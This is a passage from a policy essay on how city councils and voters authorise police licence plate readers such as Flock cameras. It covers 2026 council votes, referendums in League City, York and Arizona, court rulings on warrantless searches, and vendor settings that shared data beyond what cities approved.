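Elections are an imprecise check, though. A resident casts one vote to cover cameras, housing, rubbish collection and everything else, and may agree with a council member on all but the cameras. Some of the people the cameras record can't vote in the city. Elections also can't reverse every effect of the decision, since a new council can take down a camera but can't recall data that the police have already shared. So voters' ability to remove the council justifies a one-year contract much better than a three-year one.

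### Objections that a majority can't simply outvote

A vote counts each person equally, however much they care about the outcome. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If 60,000 residents would each gain a little from the cameras and 40,000 would each lose twice as much, the cameras would win the vote even though the total loss would be a third larger than the total gain.

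Supporters of police cameras can feel as strongly as objectors. Cleveland councilman Michael Polensek said he never wanted to explain to a bereaved family that the police couldn't track the killer. In Oxford, Ohio, Jason Bracken, the one member who voted to keep the cameras, wrote that the probable harm from misuse was likely lower, "if not a lot lower", than the harm of losing a tool that deters and solves crime. Bracken was right to compare these harms, but his comparison leaves out how long each one lasts. If a city waits six months to buy cameras, it may fail to solve some crimes, and for those victims the loss can be permanent, but the city can still buy the cameras afterwards. If a city's records reach an abusive ex-partner or an immigration officer, it can't undo that by changing its policy.

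Keeping records for less time reduces this harm without removing the cameras. Oklahoma City's police said they would keep records for seven days instead of 30. A wrongful search would then reveal less than a quarter as much of a driver's past. Bacy said this would not limit investigations. If so, it is unclear why the department had kept the data for 30 days since 2023.

The burden may also fall mostly on one group. When Columbia, Missouri, first approved Flock cameras in 2024, Councilman Roy Lovelady told colleagues that he was the only Black and brown member voting and that calling the police was a different experience for him than for them. Columbia has a sanctuary ordinance, and another member, Valerie Carroll, feared the cameras would create records that others could use against residents. Lovelady voted no, according to The Maneater, the University of Missouri's student newspaper, and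 he and Carroll lost 5–2. The majority could fairly reply that crime is unevenly spread too, but it was asking Lovelady's constituents to trust a system based on an experience of the police that they may not have shared.

A council also has reason to hold back when nobody outside the department can check the department's promises. In Oklahoma City, one of the officers, a sergeant, used the readers for personal reasons between December 2024 and April 2025 and received a three-day suspension. The Black Wall Street Times reports that an internal audit found the misuse, but Councilwoman JoBeth Hamon said it came to light only because a resident complained, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*. Residents had little way to find out whether the audit had caught the misuse, if slowly, or missed it, because the department did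 not publish reports on its use of Flock. The department also did not say what discipline the officer in the second case had received.

Richmond's case is worse in one respect, because its chief didn't know what the system was doing. A national search feature exposed the city's data from early 2023 until February 2025, when a civilian employee learned of it and had it turned off. A supervisor apparently never passed this on, and the chief found out only in November. Any assurance he gave the council before then would have been wrong, even though he believed it.

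The number of searches makes checking even harder. A Signal Cleveland analysis found that nearly 8 million searches ran through Cleveland's data between January and mid-May 2026, most of them as part of nationwide searches by agencies elsewhere. That is more than 50,000 a day, too many for any auditor to read. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes the cameras, has counted 22 cases in which people accused officers of using plate readers improperly to track former partners or others. The count includes only cases that came to light, so it doesn't measure how common misuse is. A council should therefore give little weight to a promise unless someone outside the police can test it, and more weight to a limit that removes the opportunity for misuse, such as closing the database to other agencies.

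### Rights that a council can't give away

Cleveland Scene reports that an activist told Cleveland's council, "You are consenting on behalf of every Cleveland resident" to the collection of data on their movements. A council can't give that consent if a constitutional right protects those movements. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police often need a judge's warrant before doing anything that counts as a search.

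American courts disagree about whether looking up a plate reader's records is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which involved a single trip, the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements from one place to another. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. One plate reader photograph resembles the first case, but a query that returns weeks of photographs resembles the second.

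Two federal judges sided with the police in early cases about licence plate readers. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (27 January 2026), Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city of Norfolk, Virginia, whose cameras had photographed two residents' vehicles hundreds of times in about four months. He reasoned that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements, but added that the balance "could conceivably tip the other way" as networks grow. In northern Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese refused to exclude plate reader evidence from a robbery case but thought that a "dragnet" might well be coming.

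In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, ruled the other way. A sheriff's deputy had looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate, and received a month of data showing more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the use of the cameras "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence. In late November Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, was not persuaded by that reasoning and relied on the older rule about public roads (Sanders 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

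Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says such challenges are still unlikely to succeed. The Norfolk residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, whose ruling would bind federal trial courts in five states. They have a useful precedent from that court, which ruled in 2021 against surveillance planes that photographed most of Baltimore by day. The Policing Project, which Barry Friedman founded at New York University, argues in *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) that Norfolk's programme is a search because its reach is so wide.

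A council still has to use its own judgment. In August, Bacy cited two federal rulings as proof that Oklahoma City's cameras were constitutional, and by October a federal judge elsewhere in the state had excluded evidence from a plate reader search. Such a ruling keeps evidence out of one prosecution but leaves the cameras running, and other trial judges are free to disagree. The rulings also mostly concern how police search the records, which a council can regulate without waiting for the Supreme Court. It could let officers check whether a passing car is stolen but require a warrant to look up where a car has been over several days. Limits on searches would then depend less on which judge hears a case.

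### Seven councils in one year

| City | Vote in 2026 | Result and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City | 5–3 to renew | 90 cameras until June 2027; shorter storage; no automatic national sharing; no immigration or reproductive health searches |
| Cleveland, Ohio | 9–6 to renew | 100 cameras for six months; no outside access without a warrant; quarterly reports to the council |
| Richmond, California | 4–3 to switch back on | Until 31 December, then a new evaluation |
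| Carrollton, Texas | Renewed | 82 cameras for three years |
| Columbia, Missouri | 5–2 not to renew | Contract ends in March 2027; council asks for alternatives |
| Oxford, Ohio | 6–1 to terminate | Police chief to notify Flock |
| El Paso, Texas | 8–0 to remove | Cameras gone within 60 days; no similar system unless the council directs it |

Richmond's vice mayor, Doria Robinson, told Flock's representative that the company was not trustworthy, then voted to turn its licence-plate readers back on. She reasoned that residents drive through neighbouring cities with readers anyway, so keeping Richmond's off would do little to protect them from surveillance and might attract criminals. This is a serious practical point, but every city in the region could make the same argument, and then none could refuse the readers.

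Most of the approvals were short, which suggests that members had doubts. Cleveland's council president, Blaine Griffin, called the city's six-month extension a "transition opportunity" to study safeguards and other vendors (WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026)). In Carrollton, residents petitioned to remove the license plate readers, and the mayor answered that the technology had solved crimes and found missing people (Escamilla-Wendell's *Carrollton residents call for removal of Flock license plate readers* (2026)). On 15 September the council renewed the contract for three years, despite complaints about surveillance, transparency and cost (Rivas Valenzuela's *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract* (2026)). Two months later the police put an officer on paid leave during an audit of Flock searches, begun after community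 concerns (Brown and Freemon's *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity* (2026)). The leave doesn't prove that the officer did anything wrong, but an audit before the renewal could have informed the vote.

Councils that ended their contracts argued mostly about who else could see the data. Oxford's police review commission had advised keeping the cameras with safeguards, including cutting the agencies with access from 2,215 to those in the surrounding counties. WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* reports that Councilman Bill Snavely said the city had a very good police department but worried about the others. Oxford's council overruled its commission to remove the cameras, while San Diego's had once overruled its advisory board to keep them. Both councils were entitled to do this because elected members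 must answer for the decision, but a council that rejects expert advice after loud protest should explain its decision to quieter residents too.

Earlier in the year, El Paso's council voted 6–2 against dropping Flock. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras, and the city's police stopped using the ones the state had paid for. On 15 September the council voted to remove all the Flock cameras. City Representative Chris Canales, who had sponsored both attempts, called Flock untrustworthy and its system prone to misuse. The police chief said that the cameras sped up investigations and were used under strict oversight (Tricarico (2026), in *El Paso City Council votes to remove Flock cameras, prohibit new contracts*). Nothing suggests that residents' opinions had changed as much as the vote did, so the near-reversal is weak evidence that the council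 had listened to them. But in a second vote that day, the council required the city to get its direction before signing with any similar vendor, which directly strengthened the test of authorisation.

Columbia's council voted 5–2 on 9 November not to renew its contract with Flock, reversing an earlier 5–2 approval, after a hearing where dozens of residents urged it to leave the company (Matos's *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (2026)). It had called the hearing six months before the contract ran out, so it avoided the problem Troy had with automatic renewal. Within about a week the council asked for alternatives to Flock, which suggests that at least some members objected to the company more than to the technology.

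These seven votes can't show how often councils approve plate readers. Reporters cover contested votes, and a renewal that passes on a consent agenda rarely makes the news. It is also easy to find a different set of reported votes. Jefferson City, Missouri, renewed its Flock agreement with one dissent (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). Stockton, California, unanimously approved a $3.15 million expansion after more than an hour of objections (CBS News Sacramento, *Stockton expands contract with Flock Safety after public pushback regarding data sharing*). In June, Signal Cleveland put the number of cities that had cancelled or declined to renew in the dozens, while Flock's network covers more than 5,000 communities. Such cities were therefore probably still a small share, although many of those communities had not yet had a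 contract up for a vote.

### Should the neighbourhoods that carry the burden count for more?

Cleveland's council voted 9–6 for the cameras, largely along geographic lines. Most East Side members voted in favour, and five of the six votes against came from the West Side. At the first committee hearing, Polensek looked from the Black clergy who supported the contract to the mostly white opponents and said that some people didn't understand what was happening to their neighbours on the East Side. Joe Jones, another supporter, asked the city to move the cameras into his ward if other members didn't want them.

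It seems right that people who live with the most crime, and often the most policing, should have a larger say than people who live with little of either. In Cleveland, that principle would mostly strengthen the case for the cameras, because Flock's survey found that support tended to be higher among Black and Latino residents. However, Axios reports that the company recruited the 1,036 respondents through targeted digital advertising, which may miss people who distrust the company.

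The East Side was divided, however. Stephanie Howse-Jones, the only East Side council member to vote no, said that her ward had more cameras of all kinds than any other and was "not more safe". Brenda Bickerstaff, an activist and private investigator, had seen footage clear her clients but asked who would oversee the police who monitor the data. Minor, who works with immigrant families, first backed the contract because of crime and later called for a pause.

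Giving extra weight to the most burdened residents also requires deciding which burdens count. One resident may live on a street that has had three shootings, and another may be stopped by police because of a false match. An immigrant, who may live in any neighborhood, risks having records of their trips reach federal agents. Councilman Tanmay Shah, from the West Side, objected to treating the protection of immigrants as a cost to Black residents. No formula would turn these burdens into votes, and members who claim to speak for the most burdened will tend to choose the burden that suits their side.

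Polensek and Griffin considered a different solution, an amendment that would have let members keep plate readers out of their wards. Its appeal is that Jones could have his cameras and Shah could refuse them. But a ward could refuse only the cameras on its own streets, so a West Side resident who works on the East Side would still appear in the city's single database. Even a citywide refusal would leave most of the recording in place, because the city has only 100 of the more than 1,700 plate readers in Cuyahoga County.

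It is probably better to divide influence by subject. Neighbourhoods can reasonably have the larger say over where cameras go and how many there are, because they live with the crime and policing that follow. Rules on who may search the data affect every driver, so those rules should give the most weight to the people misuse would hurt most, wherever they live. Cleveland's July terms came close to this. East Side members kept the cameras, and the council barred Flock from sharing the data without a warrant and cut off a regional intelligence centre whose users include federal agencies. The opponents still voted no, but their objections had changed what the majority could do.

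Near the end of the six months, Lewis (2026) reported in *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails* that the council expected to vote on 7 December on an agreement with Axon, a competitor of Flock. Changing vendors addresses the concerns of council members who distrusted Flock, but not the objection of Tessa Xuan, a West Side resident who had told the council that the city should not collect data about everyone's daily movements without a warrant.

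## Should residents vote on the system themselves?

Public votes on a single automated system are rare. In 2026 the councils of Oklahoma City, Cleveland and El Paso made their own decisions about plate readers, while League City, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people, asked its voters. The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that cancelled plate reader contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Elected or appointed officials made all 30 of the cancellations it lists for October 2026.

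### League City's advisory vote

In 2022, a state agency that fights vehicle crime gave League City's police a grant for plate readers (Atlas of Surveillance's *League City Police Department*). By the summer of 2026, the city had 55 Flock cameras on its main roads and 16 more awaiting state permits. The police said that in about a year the cameras had helped with 305 investigations, including homicides, and with the recovery of $1 million in stolen property (Community Impact's *League City voters could decide whether Flock cameras are used* (2026)). At $2,500 a year per camera, the price Government Technology reported when the network was expanding, all 55 would cost about $137,500 a year. The police therefore had a reasonable case for keeping the cameras, even if they contributed to only part of those results.

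League City's mayor, Nick Long, proposed a referendum on Flock license plate readers after residents pointed to officers' misuse of Flock in nearby Houston and Pasadena. The city gained the power to call referendums only in 2025, when it updated its charter. On 11 August the council voted to put the question on the November ballot. *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot* (Atkins, 2026) reports the vote as 6–1, but *League City Councilmembers unanimously vote to allow voters to decide* (FOX 26 Houston, 2026) reports it as 7–0.

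The council also made the vote advisory by adding the words "As a nonbinding statement of voter preference" to the draft question. Long conceded that this took some power from voters, but said they could punish the council at the next election if it ignored them. Long faced that risk, as a candidate for re-election running against a member of the same council.

The question was whether the police should continue using plate readers "at fixed locations on public roadways for law enforcement purposes". It named no company, so the council could not have honoured a "no" by replacing Flock with Axon, as Denver's mayor did. But it did not cover readers on patrol cars or settle whether officers could still search records from cameras in neighbouring cities.

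On 13 October, six days before early voting opened, the council unanimously promised to follow the result. If voters rejected the cameras, the city would remove or cover them within 72 hours of certifying the election. Runnels (2026) reports in *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* that Long told the meeting there would be "no second vote needed". The promise gave the vote much more influence, but the word "nonbinding" was still on the ballot, so people who had missed the news may have thought they were answering a survey.

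On 3 November, voters in League City, Texas, rejected Flock license plate cameras by 25,436 votes to 21,673, or 54% to 46%. These figures come from unofficial returns that were still incomplete for the part of the city in Harris County (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). By the next day the city was moving to end the programme (Spurs, 2026, *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

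### York and San Francisco

York, Maine, voted on its four Flock cameras the same day. Residents had petitioned for a ban, and the town's elected Select Board put it on the ballot after a public hearing, where people raised concerns about privacy and where the data went. The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine* reports that the police defended the cameras as useful in criminal and missing-person cases. York covered its cameras until the vote, while League City left its running. Covering them deprives the police of a tool for some weeks, but it also keeps officials from presenting a ban as a sudden loss.

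York's voters approved the ban in a measure that also requires the town to get their approval before it installs surveillance technology in future. Beryl Lipton of EFF, which campaigns against plate readers, writes that voters decided against them "overwhelmingly" (Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*). That is too strong for League City, where nearly half of voters wanted to keep the cameras.

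San Francisco's voters had gone the other way in March 2024, approving Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot to give the police more freedom to use drones, cameras and car chases. (The Proposition E of November 2026, on contract thresholds, is a separate measure.) Police Magazine's *San Francisco Voters Approve Police Drones, LPR, and Looser Pursuit Rules* (2024) reported nearly 62% in favour on election night. The certified figure was about 54%, roughly the same margin as League City's in the opposite direction.

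Proposition E also weakened the city's surveillance ordinance. The police previously needed the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before they used a new technology. They can now start using it first, submit a policy within a year, and continue unless the board rejects that policy. Unlike York's voters, who chose to make such decisions themselves, San Francisco's voters reduced their representatives' control over future systems.

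The two years between these votes probably matter, because in 2024 few people connected local cameras with immigration raids. San Francisco's ballot question was also very different. But the result shows that a public vote will not always restrict surveillance, and opponents who demand a referendum may lose it.

### What happened after Houston voted

Americans have been voting on speed and red-light cameras for much longer. In November 2010 Houston voted by about 53% to 47% to remove its red-light cameras. The city had 70 of them and a contract with the vendor, American Traffic Solutions, that ran until 2014. It switched the cameras off and asked a federal court to decide what it owed.

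In June 2011 Judge Lynn Hughes ruled the vote invalid. The campaigners had written their measure as a change to the city charter, but Hughes held that it was an attempt to repeal the 2004 ordinance that allowed the cameras. The charter gave opponents only 30 days after an ordinance passed to demand a referendum on it, so they were years too late. Mayor Annise Parker, facing a large bill for breaking the contract, turned the cameras back on in July. In August the council ended the programme, and the city later agreed to pay the vendor up to $4.8 million.

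The Kubosh brothers, who had led the petition, tried to join the case because they doubted that the city would defend a vote its leaders had opposed. Hughes refused to let them in, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that he should have, but the cameras were already gone.

League City avoided most of this trouble. Its council called the vote and then used its own power to act on the result, so no one could argue that voters had exceeded their authority. Long had also said that the city would pay whatever it owed Flock. However, the ballot should have stated that cost and did not. People can reasonably want the cameras gone next year but not want to pay several million dollars to remove them now.

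Most local votes on traffic cameras have gone against them. Voters in Cincinnati banned them in 2008, and about 73% of voters in Anaheim, California, did so in 2010. More than three quarters voted to restrict them in Cleveland in 2014, and about two thirds voted for a ban in Tucson, Arizona, in 2015. But voters in East Cleveland, Ohio, kept their cameras in 2011 after officials warned that losing the revenue would mean layoffs.

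Opinion surveys found more support for red-light cameras than ballots did. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, polled drivers in 14 large cities that had the cameras and found about two thirds in favour. The institute supports cameras, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Petitions for a ballot succeed where opponents are numerous and organised, and drivers who have been fined have more reason to vote than those who have never noticed a camera. The results therefore can't show how cities that never held a ballot would have voted.

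Houston's vote also let economists study the cameras' effects. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020), Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher compared crashes before and after the city removed the cameras. Right-angle collisions, which the cameras are meant to prevent, became more common, while other crashes, such as rear-end collisions, became less common, perhaps because drivers no longer braked hard to avoid a fine. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total accidents or injuries. Voters didn't know this in 2010, but their choice does not seem to have made the roads more dangerous.

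### Arizona makes local votes compulsory

Arizona's Proposition 319 will give many more residents a vote on traffic cameras. In January 2026, Republican opponents of the cameras set out to put a complete ban to voters, which the state's legislators can do without the governor's signature. Governor Katie Hobbs had vetoed a similar bill the year before, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Axios' *Capitol Roundup* (2026) reports that a Senate committee backed the measure on a party-line vote.

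The version that reached the ballot, the Arizona Senate's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026), was milder. It forbids a city or state agency from using speed or red-light cameras unless it has a signed contract by 31 December 2026. A city with such a contract must ask its voters at the next general election whether to keep the cameras. If they vote no, the city has 90 days to stop using them. If they vote yes, it may continue for ten years and must then ask again.

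Arizona's Proposition 319, which forces local votes on traffic cameras, passed on 3 November with 61% of the vote, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras* (2026). KGUN 9's *Arizona voters to decide future of traffic enforcement cameras* (2026) reports that Phoenix, Tempe, Mesa, Scottsdale and Paradise Valley all use the cameras. Local votes are likely in November 2027. Mesa has cameras at 17 junctions and in nine school zones, where the city credits them with cutting average speeds by five miles an hour.

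Supporters presented the measure as a transfer of power to residents. One of their arguments, published in the Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 319* (2026), was that voters "deserve control over how their communities are policed". The measure will give Mesa's residents a vote they didn't have before, but it takes control away from residents of towns without cameras, who could not now adopt them even if every one of them wanted to.

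The Arizona Public Health Association made this objection before the election, in its *Prop 319 Debate on Arizona PBS KAET Thursday at 5 and 10pm*. It accepted that residents should periodically confirm a council's decision to use cameras, but it asked readers to imagine a town that has twice the population and a dangerous junction in ten years, although it doesn't need red-light cameras today. Opponents who wrote to the Arizona Secretary of State added that the state's traffic deaths had risen 70% since 2010. Arizona's constitution protects laws that voters have approved, so legislators can't simply repeal the measure, and lifting the ban would probably take another statewide vote.

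Proposition 319 also does not require state agencies with existing contracts to hold a vote. It covers only cameras that catch drivers speeding or disobeying traffic signals, so councils still decide on police plate readers. Marisa Rivera, a Mesa driver, told The Phoenix Focal that she disliked the idea of cameras being used to track people and give the data to police. She will get a vote on the speed cameras, but the measure gives her none on plate readers, which fit her complaint best.

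These recent measures also affect who will decide on the next system.

| Vote | What voters chose | Who decides on the next system |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, March 2024 | More freedom for the police | The police at first, and the board can later refuse |
| League City, November 2026 | No fixed plate readers | The council |
| York, November 2026 | No Flock cameras | The voters |
| Arizona, November 2026 | No new traffic camera programmes | Nobody locally, after 31 December 2026 |

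### What a ballot does better than a hearing

In League City 47,109 people voted on the cameras, about two in five residents counting children, and no hearing comes near that. At Eureka's hearing only one of about 50 speakers supported plate readers. A council that relied on a similar crowd in League City would not have guessed that 21,673 people wanted to keep the cameras. Each vote also counted the same, whether the voter was a police union official or someone who had thought about the question for a minute in the queue.

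A secret ballot also protects people on either side who would be afraid to speak at a hearing, though it doesn't help non-citizens or commuters, who generally can't vote.

A ballot measure also lets residents vote on one issue separately from all the others, which an ordinary election can't do. In Arizona, voters approved most of the measures that Republican legislators had put to them and gave Democrats control of both legislative chambers on the same day (Gluck 2026, *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures*). The party vote alone would have been a poor guide to what they thought about traffic cameras.

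A vote by residents is the clearest authorisation a system can get. If they vote for cameras, the council has permission for that particular purchase, not just a general mandate. A vote against them is just as specific, and a police chief will find it hard to bring the proposal back six months later under another name.

### Who writes the question

Voters can answer only the question on the ballot. League City's question was short and fairly neutral, but it mentioned law enforcement without saying that more than 400 agencies could search the data. Mentioning the agencies but not the police would have slanted it the other way. Arizona's official title was worse because it consisted mostly of the numbers of the statutes the measure would change, so voters had to rely on the description printed with it.

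A 2025 Texas law offers a partial remedy by having the Secretary of State review a city's ballot wording for anything "misleading, inaccurate, or prejudicial" (Texas Secretary of State, *Election Advisory No. 2026-06*, 2026). The review applies only to home-rule cities, broadly the larger ones that write their own charters, and it can't make a ballot question cover everything voters should know. A neutral pamphlet with the impact report, the contract's cancellation cost and an argument from each side would tell them more.

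Even a fair question may offer voters too few choices. The most popular answer in the National Policing Institute's survey was to keep existing plate readers under new restrictions, and a yes-or-no ballot has no such option. Long said that if League City kept its cameras, it would consider new privacy rules and a residents' oversight committee. Voters who wanted cameras only with such rules had to guess whether the council would adopt them. Some of the 25,436 may have voted no because they didn't trust it to.

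A second question could have asked whether the city should adopt published limits on the cameras if they stayed. Switzerland does something similar when its government proposes an alternative to a citizens' initiative. Voters can approve both and mark which they prefer if both pass. A Texas council would have to be careful in copying this, because state law now forbids cities to obstruct a petition by placing a contrary measure on the same ballot. The rule has a good reason, since a council could otherwise split the vote with a confusing rival measure. It would not have stopped League City from asking a second question, because its council, not a petition, had called the election.

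### Turnout and money

League City put its question on the same ballot as the national midterms, which brought out people who would not have come to vote on cameras alone. Kyle and Laredo, two other Texas cities, plan to vote on plate readers in May. Local elections in May usually attract far fewer voters, and in *Timing and Turnout* (2014) the political scientist Sarah Anzia showed that organised groups have more influence when elections are held apart from national ones. Here those groups could be the police union or the campaign against Flock. Whichever group gained influence, a May ballot would lose some of its advantage over a public hearing.

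Money is a more obvious worry, since a vendor with contracts in thousands of communities has a strong reason to spend heavily on one city's referendum. In Houston, American Traffic Solutions paid for most of the campaign to keep the cameras and still lost. In San Francisco, the technology investor Chris Larsen gave at least $250,000 to support Proposition E, which won, though nobody knows whether his donation decided the result. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of American ballot measures, found that business groups have trouble using money to pass new laws but are better at blocking measures they dislike. This suggests that a vendor would find it easier to defeat a ban than to win approval for a new network.

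Unsure voters often choose "no", which gives whoever drafts the question a small advantage. A "no" vote was a vote to remove the cameras in League City and to keep them in York. Opponents of the cameras won in both places, so which side "no" favored probably didn't decide either vote.

### When the burden falls on a few

Voters can ignore a minority just as councils can. California holds enough referendums for researchers to compare how often each racial or ethnic group wins. *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, 2002) found that, across all measures, Black, Latino and Asian American voters were on the winning side almost as often as white voters. But Latino voters lost much more often on the small set of measures aimed at minorities.

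A Swiss study suggests why it may be safer to leave such decisions to a council. Many Swiss municipalities once let residents vote on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, until court rulings forced them to hand the decision to elected councils. Using data from about 1,400 municipalities, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% after the change. The rise was larger for the most marginalised groups. Voters could reject someone without giving a reason, but politicians had to justify a rejection and might have to defend it in court.

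Voting on a camera network differs from voting on a named person, but the Swiss finding is directly relevant to a system like Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Most voters would never be subject to it, many would like the idea of catching cheats, and none would have to explain why false accusations were acceptable. A citywide referendum would be a bad way to approve such a model, and a "yes" would make later complaints from claimants easier to dismiss. Plate readers are better suited to a public vote because almost every driver shares some of the burden, although immigrants and heavily policed neighbourhoods still bear more of it. The limits that protect these groups from a council majority should also apply to a majority of voters.

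### Do the losers accept the result?

Norwegians rejected membership of the European Union or its predecessor in 1972 and 1994. In an experiment reported in *Conditional legitimacy* (2019), Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked people in Norway to consider an imagined new referendum on membership, and randomly varied the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side. People thought the result more legitimate when turnout was high, when the majority was clear and when their own side had won. The last effect fits the Swedish finding that outcomes matter more to people than procedures.

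These answers concerned a hypothetical vote on a much larger subject, so they can't predict how League City's 21,673 losing voters feel. They suggest, though, that a 54% majority will settle an argument less firmly than 70% would, and that Kyle and Laredo might find it hard to defend a narrow result on a low turnout in May.

Requiring a minimum turnout is a poor answer because it can make staying home more effective than voting "no". Italy counts a referendum to repeal a law only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so supporters of the law often urge people not to vote. It is better to hold the vote on the day of a general election and to announce beforehand what majority the council will act on. League City's council did both, committing itself to a simple majority three weeks before the result was known, so the losing side could not fairly complain that the council had chosen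 the rule to suit the result.

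## Does the approval still hold once the system changes?

A council or a referendum approves a system as it was described at the time. Most automated systems keep changing afterward, because the vendor runs the software on its own servers and can alter it remotely. A city's cameras may look the same while the number of agencies that can search their records rises from a few dozen to several hundred.

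Some changes need no new vote, because no council could debate every bug fix. But if an old power can't cover a new method by implication, as Friedman and Ponomarenko argue, an approval covers only what the people who gave it could have foreseen. A reasonable rule would require a new vote only when a change affects who can see the data, what the system records or infers, what officials use it for, how long the records are kept or which company holds them. An impact report describes these things, so if any of them changes, the description the council voted on is no longer true.

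### Mountain View's search settings

The council in Mountain View, California, approved a pilot of Flock license plate readers in May 2024. Under the police department's policy, other California agencies needed the department's approval before searching the data, and state law forbids sharing plate reader data outside California. The first camera went live on 14 August 2024. From then until November, a nationwide search setting was on, which Flock had enabled without the department's permission or knowledge, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). The federal bodies that searched the camera's data included firearms investigators in Kentucky and Tennessee and an air force base in Virginia.

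Only one camera was running at that point. A statewide setting exposed much more, covering 29 of the 30 cameras until the department turned it off on 5 January 2026. The department had approved about 75 agencies, but more than 250 others ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). One search can cover many cities' cameras at once, so most of these probably returned nothing from Mountain View, and the total measures how exposed the records were rather than how many drivers agencies looked up.

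The department audited the system, but it mostly checked its own officers' searches. It found the problem during a deeper review, prompted partly by a records request from the newspaper. The police chief, Mike Canfield, switched off every camera on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract. Canfield still called plate readers an essential tool and credited them with helping to investigate burglaries and a kidnapping.

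### Pflugerville's 1.6 million searches

Pflugerville, a Texas city of about 68,000 people, had authorised 83 agencies to access its Flock camera data. Records that a resident obtained under the state's public information law showed that 459 outside organisations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras in six months, as FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reports. The city's own police ran 5,078 in the same period. Staff concluded that their settings had been right and that the system had shared the data anyway.

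Council member Jonathan Coffman said a staff investigation found that the system was set to block statewide and national sharing. A city spokesperson said Flock had since disclosed a bug that let the city's records appear in national searches, and that Flock's monthly reports to the police had not shown it (Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*). KEDT (2026) places more responsibility on the police, reporting that they shared data with more than 400 agencies but had formal agreements with only 83. By either account, far more agencies had access than the city's policy allowed.

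On 25 August 2026 the council voted unanimously not to renew the lease, which would have cost $87,500 a year (Community Impact). The old contract had ended on 31 July, but the cameras kept running while the two sides negotiated. The proposed renewal included updated privacy and data policies, but these would have been of little use if the software did not follow the city's settings. In October the council passed rules on AI, surveillance and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

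### New uses

A system can drift from its original purpose without any fault in the software. San Diego bought streetlight cameras to collect traffic data, and they became a police tool. In Texas, a sheriff's office searched data from more than 83,000 Flock plate readers for a woman it suspected of managing her own abortion, according to EFF, which cited reporting by 404 Media. The sheriff said deputies were worried about her safety. That is roughly Flock's whole network, so the search must have reached towns whose councils had approved the cameras to find stolen cars.

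### The contract that Berkeley's police board read

In March 2026, police in Berkeley, California, asked the council to put their plate readers, fixed cameras, drones and feeds from private cameras under one master agreement with Flock. They said Flock was the only vendor that met all their criteria and that a single system would be more secure and easier to control than a patchwork, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026).

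Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, an appointed body of residents, received the agreement less than 27 hours before its meeting. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board accepted that a single vendor would bring operational benefits and that the contract left ownership of the data with the city. But it identified several terms that no police report to the council had disclosed.

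| Subject | What the contract allowed | What the board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Change of owner | Flock could transfer the contract to a company that bought it, without the city's consent | The city's written consent first |
| Anonymised data | Flock could keep and use it permanently, including for its other products | A licence that ends with the contract |
| Upgrades | Flock could make any it thought necessary to stay competitive | Written consent for changes to access or sharing |
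| Liability | Flock would owe at most a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 a programme | A higher limit for data breaches |
| Leaving early | The city could leave only if Flock became insolvent or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days | Exit on reasonable notice |

A company that bought Flock would normally take on its obligations under the contract, so the city would still own its data. However, the council would not have chosen that company to hold years of location records. A sale became less hypothetical on 2 December 2026, when Flock cut 28% of its staff after slower growth, according to *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026). The layoffs don't mean that a sale is coming, but a city that signs for several years should plan for one.

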